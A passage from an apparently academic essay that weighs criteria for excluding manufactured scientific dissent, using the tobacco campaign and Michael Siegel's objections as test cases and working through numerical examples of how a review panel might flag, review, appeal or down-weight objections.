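3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, judges that the tobacco campaign meets all four. But a useful rule must also clear sincere dissenters, such as Siegel in tobacco control. His *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* says that anti-smoking groups made inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke. Although he had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, people accused him of taking tobacco money, and a policy email list expelled him in what it called a "dictatorial (but perhaps benevolent) decision".

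| Condition | The tobacco campaign | Siegel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences | Met: smokers and people near them fell ill and died | Arguably met, if the danger is greater than he thinks |
| Violated standards | Met by much of the research, but not by sound work such as Prusiner's | Apparently not met |
| Producers favoured over the public | Met: the companies demanded ever more proof of harm | Arguably met, since asking for stronger evidence suits tobacco companies |
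| Different people bear the risks | Met: companies stood to lose money, the public its health | Met, for the same reason |

Only the condition on standards clearly separates Siegel from the campaign. The other three conditions would apply to almost anyone who questions a warning about an industry's product.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to that condition in particular. Miller reports their argument that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, for instance because one side treats as noise what the other treats as a signal. They also point out that the conditions miss obvious cases, such as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or who reject childhood vaccines, because these people oppose drug companies' interests instead of serving them. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to cover every case, but a rule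 that misses these cases is less useful.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". They also reject tests based on money, bad faith or credentials, as Furman explains in a review of their 2018 book (both are titled *The Fight against Doubt*). A ban on financial interests, for example, would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that bad dissent does little damage where people trust scientists. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki turned to AIDS deniers because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, which led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. But building trust takes years, and the tobacco campaign worked partly by weakening it.

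Miller thinks a rule can still work. He would reject dissent that fails any of three tests: it must come from a politically legitimate process, distribute the risks of error fairly, and use a workable standard of evidence. His example of an unworkable standard is a study of genetically modified corn. In the first experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. The tobacco campaign fails Miller's tests too, but Siegel might fail the fairness test if a judge thought his view put bystanders at unfair risk.

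Whether dissent has to fail one test or all of them makes a large difference. Suppose each test catches 90% of manufactured objections and wrongly catches 10% of sincere ones, and the tests' errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Sincere objections flagged, of 950 | Manufactured objections flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 95 | 45 |
| Any of Miller's three | 257 | 50 |
| All four of Biddle and Leuschner's | Fewer than 1 | 33 |

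Requiring all four conditions seems to protect sincere dissenters almost completely, unless an objection to a health warning meets three of them almost automatically. In that case, only the test of standards filters objections, and the rule again flags 95 sincere ones.

Other replies adjust the conditions. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) argues that the harm comes from skewed research combined with effective publicity, and that severe consequences only help the harm to occur. This fits the tobacco campaign well, since newspaper advertisements did more for it than its experiments did. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, would treat each condition as a matter of degree and weigh them together. The verdict could then change over time, so Fisher's hypothesis could count as reasonable when he proposed it and as harmful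 once the industry was repeating it against overwhelming evidence. But someone still has to set the weights, and that person may already dislike the dissent.

### Lowering the cost

None of these criteria is reliable enough to justify automatic exclusion, but a panel can use them to choose which objections to review more closely. Karr and colleagues recommend examining drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work. At half an hour each, reviewing the 140 flagged objections takes 70 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewers judge 80% of each kind correctly, they restore 76 of the 95 sincere objections that automatic exclusion would have removed, leaving 19 excluded, but they also readmit nine manufactured ones.

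Appeals take the panel less work than review before exclusion, but they help only people who use them. If 30% of the 95 wrongly flagged objectors appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the panel restores about 23 people. Organised campaigns have the resources to appeal, while a person who needs anonymity may not dare to. Review before exclusion doesn't require objectors to spend time on an appeal or risk being identified.

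The panel can also reduce a flagged objection's weight instead of removing it. Manufactured objections make up 5% of the total when the panel counts all 1,000 objections equally, 0.6% when it removes everything flagged, and 1.8% when it counts each flagged objection as a quarter. The quarter weight keeps most of the benefit of removal and still counts every sincere objector at least partly.

Giving flagged objections less weight makes sense when counting objectors but not when judging their arguments, since a sound argument is equally sound from a suspicious source. If the panel reads objections in order of weight and runs out of time, it may never read the flagged ones. Setting aside time for a random sample of them would give each a chance of being read.

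*Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses publishing minority reports from expert committees, much as US Supreme Court justices publish dissenting opinions. The dissenters lose the vote, but later readers can check their reasons. Tobacco companies would have welcomed such a platform, so a minority report should state who funded it and how much of the evidence supports each side.
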